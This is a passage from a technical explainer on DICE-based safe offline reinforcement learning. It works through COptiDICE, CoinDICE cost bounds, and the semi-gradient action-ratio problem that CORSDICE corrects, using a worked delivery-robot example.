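$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{D}}\left[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right] = \sum_{s,a} d^{D}(s,a)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}\,r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

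The same ratios turn the logged costs into the average cost of $\pi$.

| State and action | Decisions in the log | Ratio for "short route, always slow" | Ratio for the best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot, short route | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing, slow | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Crossing, speed | 40 | 0 | 0.25 |

On the short route, the delivery robot receives its reward at the crossing. If it always slows there, the ten logged slow crossings each have a weight of 10 and a reward of 10. They contribute $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ over 100 trips, which is the correct 10 per trip. The 40 speeding trips have zero weight, so they no longer make the short route look dangerous for a robot that slows. Under the best policy within the cost limit, slow crossings have a weight of 9, and speeding trips have a weight of 0.25 and a reward of 12. This policy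 earns $(10 \times 9 \times 10 + 40 \times 0.25 \times 12)/100 = 10.2$ per trip at a cost of $40 \times 0.25 / 100 = 0.1$.

Importance sampling, an older approach, weights each whole trajectory by the product of its action ratios, which for a slow trip is $2 \times 5 = 10$. This product becomes extremely erratic in long tasks. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random on each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Only about one logged trajectory in a million matches the new policy throughout. Importance sampling gives that trajectory a weight of about a million and all the others zero. If the choices do not affect which state comes next, the visitation ratio is 2 for every first action, and half of all logged decisions contribute to the estimate.

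### Learning the ratios from the log

In a large problem nobody knows $d^{\pi}$, so the ratios have to come from the data. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, showed how to estimate them without knowing which policy or policies produced the log. They start from a fact about parabolas: for positive $m$, the expression $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. The function $x(s,a)$ that minimises

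$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[x(s,a)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[x(s,a)\right]$$

is therefore the visitation ratio. The second term still requires samples from the new policy. To remove it, Nachum and colleagues write $x$ as the difference between a function $\nu$ at one step and its discounted average at the next:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[\nu(s',a')\right].$$

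Along a trajectory, the $\nu$ subtracted at each step cancels the $\nu$ added at the next, leaving only the first. The second term therefore becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$, which the algorithm can estimate from starting states alone.

For the robot that always slows, counting visits per trip and ignoring discounting, the objective is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.5\,(\nu_{\text{depot}}-\nu_{\text{crossing}})^2 + 0.1\,\nu_{\text{crossing}}^2\right] - \nu_{\text{depot}} .$$

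Its minimum lies at $\nu_{\text{crossing}} = 10$ and $\nu_{\text{depot}} = 12$. The differences are 2 at the depot and 10 at the crossing, the same ratios as before.

The method requires that the data include every state-action pair the new policy visits and that the ratios have a finite upper limit. *GenDICE* (2020) covers long-run averages as well as discounted ones, and it also works with data of unknown origin.

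### A linear programme with a cost limit

DualDICE evaluates a given policy. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to finding a policy, by solving for the visitation ratios of the best one. *COptiDICE* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds a cost limit and started this line of methods in safe offline learning.

Its unknown is a visitation distribution $d$, and the problem is the linear programme from the first section with one added penalty:

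$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{d \ge 0}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d^{D}) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[c(s,a)\right] \le \tilde\kappa, \\
& d(s) = \gamma\,I_d(s) + (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the frequency of visits to state $s$, whatever the action, $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $I_d(s)$ is the frequency with which the decisions in $d$ lead to $s$ at the next step. The cost limit on the scale of $d$ is $\tilde\kappa = (1-\gamma)\kappa$. The last line, the flow constraint, requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it.

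The penalty measures how far $d$ strays from the log. It is an f-divergence,

$$D_f(d\,\|\,d^{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[f(w)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad w = d/d^{D},$$

where $f$ is strictly convex and $f(1)=0$. With $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$, for instance, a ratio of 1 costs nothing and a ratio of 10 costs 40.5 per unit of logged frequency. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

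To solve the programme, Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier to each constraint, $\lambda$ for the cost limit and $\nu(s)$ for the flow into each state. They then replace $d$ by $w\,d^{D}$ and collect the terms:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\,\nu}\ \max_{w \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[w(s,a)\,e(s,a) - \alpha f(w(s,a))\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s_0)\right] + \lambda\tilde\kappa,$$

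$$e(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu(s')\right] - \nu(s).$$

The multiplier $\nu(s)$ acts as the value of a state, and $e(s,a)$ as an advantage, which is how much an action gains over that value once $\lambda$ is subtracted for each unit of cost. All the averages are over logged transitions and starting states. No step evaluates an action from the new policy, so the method avoids the critic's errors on out-of-distribution actions, the usual source of inflated values.

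The inner maximisation splits into a separate problem for each pair. Setting the derivative $e - \alpha f'(w)$ to zero and excluding negative weights gives

$$w^{*}(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right).$$

With the quadratic $f$ above, this is $\max(0,\,1 + e/\alpha)$. An action with zero advantage keeps its logged frequency, one with positive advantage gets more weight, and one with an advantage of $-\alpha$ or lower gets none.

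Substituting $w^{*}$ leaves one convex minimisation over $\lambda$ and $\nu$. Its slope in $\lambda$ is the limit minus the estimated cost $\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[w^{*}c]$, so training raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. By contrast, an actor-critic method has to train a policy, its critics and a multiplier against one another, which Lee and colleagues describe as very unstable in practice. However, the minimisation is no longer convex once a neural network represents $\nu$.

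### The weights in the delivery example

Without the penalty, the multiplier is $\lambda = 2$, as in the first section, and the depot and the crossing both have a value of 10. The advantage is then $10 - 10 = 0$ for slowing and $12 - 2 - 10 = 0$ for speeding, so the two tie.

A small penalty breaks the tie. With the quadratic $f$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the solution has $\lambda = 2.0875$ and values of 9.92 at the crossing and 9.91 at the depot.

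| State and action | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage at $\alpha = 0.01$ | Weight $\max(0,\,1+e/\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | −6 | −5.91 | 0 |
| Depot, short route | 0 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Crossing, slow | 0 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Crossing, speed | 0 | −0.0075 | 0.25 |

The weights match the visitation ratios of the best policy, but they are sensitive to tiny differences in advantage. Raising the advantage of speeding by 0.01 would increase its weight from 0.25 to 1.25, and the cost from 0.1 to 0.5. A learned $\nu$ is rarely that accurate, so a very small $\alpha$ makes training sensitive to errors in $\nu$.

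The car park shortcut gets no weight because the log contains no such trip to reweight. The derivation assumes that every state-action pair has nonzero probability in the data. Lee and colleagues show that when this is false, the algorithm solves a smaller problem restricted to logged states and actions. It therefore doesn't need to detect unfamiliar actions and raise their cost, as CPQ does.

Random outcomes create a further difficulty. The advantage contains an average over next states, but a log with continuous states usually has only one next state per decision, so the algorithm computes a weight from that one outcome. *OptiDICE* proves that the resulting objective is an upper bound on the intended one, and that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic, as they are in most simulated robots.

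Elsewhere the error can be dangerous, because the weights favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. In the brake-fault case from the previous section, if the fault shows up in the next state and $\alpha$ is small, the single-outcome version would still give the slow trips a weight of 9 and the speeding trips 0.25, so it would estimate a cost of 0.1 for a route whose true cost is 0.8. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training a second network to average over next states removes this bias.

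### From weights to a policy

The ratios do not by themselves produce an action. With a small number of states and actions, the policy follows from multiplying the logged frequencies by the weights and normalising within each state:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \propto w^{*}(s,a)\,d^{D}(s,a) .$$

At the crossing this gives $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ for slowing and $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$ for speeding. For continuous actions, COptiDICE uses weighted behaviour cloning, which maximises $\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[w^{*}(s,a)\log\pi(a \mid s)]$. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary behaviour cloning.

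Weighted cloning discards data whenever the weights are small. OptiDICE's designers had tried it and found that it did not work well, because few samples remain if the best policy differs greatly from the logged one. They trained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{D},\,a \sim \pi}\left[\log w^{*}(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

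instead, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. This trains the policy on every logged state, including those that the best policy would seldom visit. It needs a cloned copy of the behaviour policy, and it evaluates the weights at actions that the new policy proposes. COptiDICE went back to the simpler procedure.

Kim and colleagues identify a related weakness. If every action in a logged state has zero weight, the weights do not define a policy there and cloning learns nothing from that state. In the delivery example, a robot that ended up at any junction along the long route by mistake would have no instructions, even though the log contains 50 trips through that junction. The choice of $f$ can reduce the problem. In their continuous tasks, Lee and colleagues used an $f$ for which weights approach zero without reaching it, but a state with negligible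 weight still contributes almost nothing to the policy.

### An upper bound on the cost

Even with correct ratios, a finite log gives only an estimate of a policy's cost. Lee and colleagues found that policies whose estimated cost met the limit often exceeded it when run, so they apply the limit to a deliberately high estimate.

The idea comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a method for computing confidence intervals. A different sample of trips would have contained the logged events in slightly different proportions, so CoinDICE searches over all reweightings of the log that stay within a certain divergence of the original and still satisfy the flow constraint. The policy's lowest and highest values over these reweightings are the ends of the interval. Finding them requires solving two optimisation problems, whereas the bootstrap, a standard alternative, would resample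 the log many times and repeat the whole evaluation for each copy.

COptiDICE needs only the upper end, for cost. Given the ratios $w$, it looks for the distribution $\tilde p$ over logged samples that makes the policy look most costly:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^{D}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $w\,\tilde p$ must also satisfy the flow constraint under the transition frequencies in $\tilde p$. That condition stops the reweighting from adding costly visits to a state without also adding the arrivals that lead there.

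The solution multiplies the frequency of each sample by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{w(s,a)\left[c(s,a)+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\right]+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0)}{\tau}\right).$$

The function $\chi$ is the multiplier for the flow constraint and behaves like a cost value, so the bracket is large for transitions that cost more than $\chi$ predicted. The number $\tau$ is the multiplier for the divergence constraint, and a larger $\epsilon$ allows a smaller $\tau$ and more extreme factors. Training finds $\tau$ and $\chi$ through another minimisation that uses only logged samples, then updates $\lambda$ using the upper bound instead of the plain estimate.

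A case in which every ratio is 1 shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a second robot always makes the same single decision, that chance causes a cost of 1 on 8 of its 100 logged trips, and that the new policy would carry on in the same way. The plain estimate is 0.08, inside the limit of 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the reweighting can count each costly trip about 1.51 times and each other trip about 0.96 times, and

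$$0.121\,\ln\frac{0.121}{0.08} + 0.879\,\ln\frac{0.879}{0.92} \approx 0.01 .$$

The upper bound is therefore about 0.12, which exceeds the limit. The policy would pass only if the log contained six or fewer costly trips.

CoinDICE also gives a rule for choosing the divergence limit $\epsilon$. Dai and colleagues prove that if the $n$ logged samples are independent, setting $\epsilon$ to $\xi/n$ gives an interval whose coverage approaches the intended level as $n$ grows. The value of $\xi$ comes from the chi-squared distribution and is 3.84 for 95% coverage. In 200 trials per setting on small simulated problems, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were narrower than those from importance sampling. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm that required a neural network, probably because the optimisation stopped short of the exact solution.

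COptiDICE does not inherit this guarantee. It reuses its existing ratios instead of re-estimating them for every reweighting, as CoinDICE does. This avoids a nested optimisation, but the bound then does not account for errors in the ratios. CoinDICE's guarantee is also for a policy fixed in advance, whereas COptiDICE searches for a policy on the same data it uses to estimate the cost. Such a search tends to find policies whose cost is underestimated from those data.

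The bound also cannot account for costs that are missing from the log, because it only reweights the logged costs. None of the ten slow trips at the delivery crossing had a cost, so the upper bound for a robot that always slows is zero at every $\epsilon$. By contrast, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that did not occur in ten independent trials is about 26%. The bound is therefore least informative where the log contains only a few examples, all without a cost, which is also where the largest ratios tend to occur.

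### Closeness to the data and caution about cost

Raising either $\alpha$ or $\epsilon$ makes COptiDICE more conservative, but the two coefficients guard against different errors. The penalty weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the policy near the logged frequencies, where the ratios are estimated from more data, and it applies to both reward and cost. Raising $\epsilon$ affects only the estimated cost.

Solving the delivery problem exactly with the quadratic $f$ shows what $\alpha$ costs in reward.

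| $\alpha$ | Share of trips on the short route | Share of trips with speeding | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 100% | 10% | 10.2 |
| 1 | 71% | 10% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 7.2 |
| Very large | 29% | 10% | 5.9 |

A strong penalty lowers the reward below the log's 7.8. The cost limit rules out copying the log, and the permitted policy closest to it takes the short route much less often, because slowing there on most trips would require large ratios. With exact estimates, the cost stays at the limit of 0.1 for every $\alpha$ in the table. Staying close to unsafe data therefore lowers reward here without adding cost, and any violation in practice must come from errors in estimating the ratios or extracting the policy.

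The reward lost to $\epsilon$ depends on what the policy must give up. If the delivery robot has to halve its speeding from 10% to 5% of trips, it loses only 0.1 in reward. It loses more if the risk comes with the whole route. Suppose the short route earns 10 but has the chance cost of 0.08 from the earlier calculation, while a long route earns 4 and has no cost. Using the plain estimate, the robot could always take the short route. If it treats 0.121 as the true cost, it can take the short route on at most 83% of trips and earns about 9.

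Neither coefficient can replace the other. A cost estimate can be too low by chance even when the policy is identical to the logged one, and a large $\alpha$ does not correct this. A large $\epsilon$ does not correct wrong ratios or account for dangers that the log never recorded.

### The original experiments

When Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE, safe offline learning had few published methods and no standard datasets, so they built their own tests. The first used 10,000 randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and four actions. Only one state, which was hard to reach, gave a reward. One action had zero cost and the others had random costs, so a safe policy always existed. The limit on average cost was 0.1, and the behaviour policy had a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11. Each log contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps.

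For $N$ trajectories, they set $\alpha = 1/N$ and $\epsilon = 0.1/N$, so both forms of caution faded as data accumulated. They compared the full method with a version that lacked the upper bound and with three other approaches:

- Behaviour cloning came to match the behaviour policy as the log grew, including its cost.
- Estimating the transition probabilities from the log and solving the resulting problem exactly led to severe violations on small logs, and there it did not even improve on the logged reward. The solver exploited states and actions that the log barely covered.
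- C-SPIBB, an existing cautious method for small problems to which Lee and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier, improved on the logged policy and violated the limit less often than the exact solver.

With data from the safe policy, COptiDICE without the upper bound performed much like C-SPIBB. Both earned more reward than the behaviour policy, but staying near the data did not ensure that they met the limit. The full method kept costs much lower and earned more reward than either C-SPIBB or the exact solver. With data from the policy at 0.11, every approach except the full method severely violated the limit. The full method generally met it, though it gave up reward when the log was very small. The pattern held for limits between 0.08 and 0.12 and for logs that mixed the two behaviour policies. These comparisons use the average cost over all 10,000 problems, so individual policies can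 exceed the limit even when the average meets it.

The second set of tests used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. A step had a cost of 1 if it broke the task's safety rule. The limit on the average cost per step was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.3 for the others. The data came from saved versions of an online learner trained under various cost limits. Each log had 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, 80% of which met the limit.

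| Method | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Generally within the limit | Very low |
| CRR, an offline method that ignores cost | Not reliably within the limit | Much higher than cloning |
| CRR with a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier | Lower than cloning on three tasks | Lower than cloning on those three |
| COptiDICE without the upper bound | Frequently over the limit | Not the deciding weakness |
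| COptiDICE | Violations less common than for the others | Much higher than cloning |

Larger values of $\epsilon$ produced more conservative policies, as intended. On the two-legged robot, Lee and colleagues also reduced the share of safe trajectories from 80% to 50% and then to 20%. Reward and cost rose together for every method. Without the upper bound, COptiDICE severely violated the cost limit on the least safe data, while the full method was more robust.

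The comparison with and without the bound is the most informative evidence here because the two versions are otherwise identical. It supports the claim that a plain estimate from visitation ratios is too unreliable to enforce a limit. The continuous tests are narrower, with five runs per task and $\alpha$ chosen separately for each task. They also suit the method because transitions in these simulators are deterministic, which removes the single-outcome bias.

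Earlier results from OptiDICE were mixed on how well the approach scales. It beat all eight earlier methods on seven of 15 standard tasks without a cost limit. In the largest maze it scored 156 against the best earlier method's 41, but on one dataset for a walking robot it scored 22 against 81. Kim and colleagues describe DICE methods as weaker than methods based on value functions in large continuous tasks. In their DSRL tests, COptiDICE's average cost exceeded the limit in all three groups of tasks. Many later variants use semi-gradient training, which ignores part of the gradient. This makes training more stable but changes what the weights mean.

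## Action ratios mistaken for visitation ratios

COptiDICE estimates a policy's cost by weighting each logged cost by its visitation ratio, so errors in the ratios lead to errors in the estimate. Semi-gradient training made DICE methods competitive on large tasks, but it produces action ratios, which only indicate which actions to prefer in a state, not how often the policy reaches that state. A cost estimate that uses them as visitation ratios can be wrong by a large factor.

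### Why DICE methods dropped part of the gradient

With the best weights substituted in and the cost limit left out, the DICE objective is

$$\min_{\nu}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s_0)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[f_0^{*}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right], \qquad f_0^{*}(y) = \max_{w \ge 0}\left[wy - f(w)\right],$$

where $e(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)$. The slope of $f_0^{*}$ at $e/\alpha$ is the weight $w^{*}$. If a neural network with parameters $\theta$ represents $\nu$, each logged transition therefore contributes the gradient

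$$w^{*}(s,a)\left[\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\nu(s') - \nabla_\theta\,\nu(s)\right].$$

*ODICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the gradient term with $\nu(s')$ the backward gradient and the term with $\nu(s)$ the forward gradient. The forward gradient raises the value of the current state towards that of its best logged actions, and the backward gradient lowers the value of the next state. Networks often represent a state and its successor similarly, so the two terms tend to cancel. If $\nabla_\theta\nu(s')$ and $\nabla_\theta\nu(s)$ were identical, only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the forward gradient would remain, which is 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

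A semi-gradient update, which most deep reinforcement learning algorithms use, removes the backward gradient by treating $\nu(s')$ as a fixed number. A second network $Q$ can then learn $r + \gamma\nu(s')$ by minimizing squared error, which also removes OptiDICE's single-outcome bias.

On its own, this change makes training unstable. *Relaxed Stationary Distribution Correction Estimation for Improved Offline Policy Optimization*, by Kim, Ki and Lee, reports that $\nu$ and $Q$ diverged. The weights are never negative, so the forward gradient can only raise $\nu$. The only term that lowers $\nu$ applies just to the states where trajectories start, and it is multiplied by $1-\gamma$. As $\nu$ rises, it raises $Q$, which raises $\nu$ further. The usual remedy is to drop the $1-\gamma$ factor and average $\nu$ over all logged states instead of starting states, so that the term pushes $\nu$ down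 at every logged state.

SemiDICE, the version that Kim and colleagues analyse in their paper on constrained learning, makes both changes. With $u = Q(s,a) - \nu(s)$ as the estimated advantage, it solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big[\nu(s) + \alpha f_0^{*}(u/\alpha)\big], \qquad \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma\nu(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a closely related method, f-DVL, which weights the first term of the $\nu$ loss by $1-b$ and the second by $b$. The paper proves that as $b$ approaches 1, $\nu$ approaches the highest value among the actions logged in the state, much as IQL's expectile does.

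On nine standard continuous locomotion datasets without costs, SemiDICE averaged 75 and OptiDICE 49, and SemiDICE scored higher on eight of the nine. On data that a hopping robot produced while it was still learning, the scores were 74 and 20. Kim and colleagues ran each method at one fixed setting, so tuning might narrow the gap. In small random problems, where they varied the settings, the difference was not significant. That fits the explanation of Mao and colleagues, because a table stores a separate value for every state, so the two gradients cannot cancel.

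### What the weights become

*An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, April 2025) proved that semi-gradient training learns action ratios. Kim and colleagues independently proved the same result in June. An action ratio is the new policy's probability of taking an action in a state, divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it.

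The proof takes one derivative. With $Q$ held fixed, the $\nu$ loss is smallest where its slope with respect to each $\nu(s)$ is zero:

$$\sum_a d^{D}(s,a)\left[1 - w^{*}(s,a)\right] = 0 .$$

Dividing by the logged frequency of the state gives

$$\sum_a \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w^{*}(s,a) = 1 .$$

The products $\pi_\beta w^{*}$ are non-negative and sum to one over actions in every state, so they form a policy, and $w^{*}$ is that policy's action ratio. This holds for any $Q$, including an inaccurate one.

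Setting the full gradient to zero gives the flow constraint instead:

$$\sum_a w^{*}(s,a)\,d^{D}(s,a) = \gamma\,I_{w^{*}}(s) + (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) .$$

Here $I_{w^{*}}(s)$ is the frequency with which the weighted logged decisions lead to $s$. This term comes from the backward gradient. Without it, the condition for each state involves no other state, so the weights satisfy the flow constraint only by coincidence, for example if the new policy visits every state exactly as often as the log does.

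Switching from starting states to logged states might seem to be the culprit, but Kim and colleagues show that it is not. The log's own visits obey the flow constraint, provided that its trajectories start from the same distribution. It follows that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s_0)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[\nu(s) - \gamma\,\nu(s')\right].$$

The right-hand side uses only logged states, and substituting it does not change the objective. The problem arises when training also ignores the gradient of $\nu(s')$ in this term, which leaves the plain average of $\nu(s)$ in SemiDICE's loss.

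Part of this was already known, since Mao and colleagues had noted that the forward gradient alone keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy's actions but does not constrain the states it visits. Even so, Kim and colleagues point out that a later method, Diffusion-DICE, described its weights as visitation ratios when they were action ratios. The mistake did no harm there, because Diffusion-DICE used the weights only to choose actions.

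f-DVL's weights need a further correction before they can serve for evaluation. Their average over the logged actions in each state is $(1-b)/b$, which is 1 only at $b = 0.5$. At $b = 0.9$ they are nine times smaller than action ratios. A cloned policy is the same either way, since it depends on the relative weights within a state, but a cost estimate would shrink by another factor of nine.

### Half the true cost

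Suppose that the delivery robot always takes the short route and speeds on 20% of trips. Its true cost is 0.2, twice the limit.

| State and action | Decisions in the log | Action ratio | State ratio | Visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depot, short route | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Crossing, slow | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Crossing, speed | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

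The behaviour policy sped on 80% of its visits to the crossing and the new policy speeds on 20%, so the action ratio for speeding is 0.25. Using it as the visitation ratio gives an estimated cost of $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$, which just meets the limit. But the new policy reaches the crossing on every trip, while the logged robots reached it on half, so the state ratio is 2. Multiplying the estimate by this ratio gives the correct cost of 0.2.

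Weighting by action ratios breaks the flow constraint. The 50 logged decisions to take the short route count as 100 arrivals at the crossing, but the decisions made there count as only $10 \times 4 + 40 \times 0.25 = 50$, so half of the weighted arrivals have no matching decision.

An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ with this estimate would settle on the wrong policy. At the true optimum, with 10% speeding, it would estimate a cost of 0.05 and lower $\lambda$ until the robot sped twice as often.

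The action-ratio estimate gives the average cost the new policy would incur if it acted in states drawn from the log, rather than in the states it would reach itself. It is too low when the policy visits dangerous states more often than they appear in the log, and too high when it visits them less often. For example, if the robot took the short route on only one trip in ten but always sped there, its true cost would be 0.1 and the estimate would be $0.4 \times 1.25 = 0.5$. Underestimation is the dangerous error, and a learner that maximises reward will tend to make it wherever the high-reward states are also the risky ones.

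Longer tasks can magnify the error. If the behaviour policy took the profitable turn half the time at each of five junctions and the new policy always takes it, the state ratio beyond the fifth junction is $2^5 = 32$. Weighting by action ratios alone then understates any cost incurred there by a factor of 32.

### Recovering the state ratio

CORSDICE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps semi-gradient training and adds a separate calculation of the state ratio. Write $w(a \mid s)$ for the action ratio that SemiDICE has learned, and $w(s)$ for the unknown ratio between the new policy's visits to a state and the log's. With $w(a \mid s)$ fixed, the flow constraint becomes

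$$w(s)\,d^{D}(s) = \gamma\,I_w(s) + (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) ,$$

where the arrivals $I_w(s)$ count each logged decision $(\bar s,\bar a)$ with weight $w(\bar s)\,w(\bar a \mid \bar s)$. There is one equation and one unknown per state, so the answer is unique. For the robot, counting visits per trip, $w(\text{depot}) = 1$ because every trip starts there. At the crossing, $0.5\,w(\text{crossing}) = 0.5 \times 2 \times 1$, which gives 2.

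A log with continuous states offers no such list of equations to solve. Kim and colleagues therefore maximise $-\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[f(w(s))]$ subject to the flow constraint. Only one set of ratios satisfies the constraint, so the added objective cannot change the solution. It does make the problem convex in a way that allows the same steps as in COptiDICE. Attaching a multiplier $\mu(s)$ to each equation and solving for $w(s)$ gives

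$$w(s) = \max\left(0,\ (f')^{-1}(A_\mu(s))\right), \qquad A_\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[w(a \mid s)\left(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\mu(s')] - \mu(s)\right)\right],$$

and substituting this back leaves a single minimisation:

$$\min_{\mu}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\mu(s_0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big[f_0^{*}(A_\mu(s))\big].$$

The calculation uses no reward or cost because it concerns only which states the policy visits. Training keeps the gradient through $\mu(s')$ this time. The derivation also relies on the action ratios averaging to one in each state, so CORSDICE builds on SemiDICE rather than f-DVL.

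With $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and no discounting, the minimum for the robot is at $\mu = -1$ in both states. $A_\mu$ is then 0 at the depot and 1 at the crossing, and adding 1 to each value gives the state ratios of 1 and 2.

$A_\mu(s)$ is still difficult to handle because it is an average inside a curved function. A continuous log usually contains only one action per state, and applying $f_0^{*}$ to single samples gives a different minimum. In the delivery example, using single samples yields a state ratio of about 1.31 at the crossing instead of 2, even if the algorithm averages correctly when it computes the final ratio. The estimated cost would rise only from 0.1 to 0.13. Unlike OptiDICE's bias, this one remains when transitions are deterministic, because the logged actions still vary.

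CORSDICE reduces the bias with an auxiliary network $A(s)$, which learns the average by squared error:

$$\min_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[\left(A(s) - w(a \mid s)\left(\gamma\mu(s') - \mu(s)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The loss for $\mu$ then becomes

$$\min_{\mu}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\mu(s_0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[(f_0^{*})'(A(s))\;w(a \mid s)\left(\gamma\mu(s') - \mu(s)\right)\right].$$

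With $A(s)$ held fixed, this loss is linear in the sampled quantity, so single samples no longer distort it. Kim and colleagues prove that it has the same gradient as the original loss if $A$ is exact, but a trained network is never exact, so some bias remains. Xu and colleagues propose almost the same fix, with an auxiliary network that learns the state ratio directly.

Each training step of CORSDICE runs through the whole chain. It updates $\nu$ and $Q$ on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, computes the action ratios, updates $A$ and $\mu$, and computes the state ratios. It then adjusts $\lambda$ by

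$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\left(\tilde\kappa - \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[w(s)\,w(a \mid s)\,c(s,a)\right]\right),$$

where $\tilde\kappa$ is the cost limit on the scale of the visitation distribution. For the robot that speeds on 20% of trips, the bracket is now $0.1 - 0.2$, so $\lambda$ rises and the speeding falls. Finally, the policy clones the logged actions, weighted by $w(a \mid s)$ alone.

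### What action ratios do well

Leaving out the state ratio often doesn't affect how a policy chooses actions. The state ratio multiplies the weight of every action in a state equally, so it cancels when those weights are normalized into probabilities. With exact weights, the action ratio and the visitation ratio give the same policy in every state that the policy visits.

Action ratios also have an advantage in states that the policy no longer visits. They average to one in each logged state, so at least one logged action there has a positive weight. Visitation ratios can all be zero in such a state, as they are at the junctions of the long route. In a grid world shown by Kim and colleagues, OptiDICE leaves several squares without any action.

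Xu and colleagues consider the same property a defect. Action ratios give positive weight to the better actions in bad states, and a network that treats similar states alike may carry those actions over to good states. The risk is greater when most of the logged behaviour is poor. CORSDICE uses action ratios for cloning and the corrected ratio only to estimate cost, whereas Xu and colleagues' method, IDRL, repeatedly deletes logged transitions whose corrected ratio is zero.

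The evidence favours using the corrected ratio to decide which transitions to delete. When Xu and colleagues filtered with action ratios instead, the average score fell from 90.8 to 56.8 on locomotion tasks, from 80.3 to 51.3 on mazes and from 74.8 to 67.8 on kitchen tasks. They attribute the fall to gaps in the trajectories. If a filter keeps one transition but deletes the next, no data supports the value of the state between them, and the algorithm overestimates it. These tasks have no costs, and the experiment does not test whether action ratios are worse for cloning on an intact log.

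Using action ratios also loses some of the protection that DICE methods were meant to provide. Kim and colleagues show that SemiDICE approximately solves a problem in which the policy is penalised for departing from the behaviour policy's actions in the states it visits. A robot that always slows at the crossing has an action ratio of 5 there but a visitation ratio of 10, because it also reaches the crossing twice as often as the behaviour policy does. The penalty on actions does not account for these more frequent visits.

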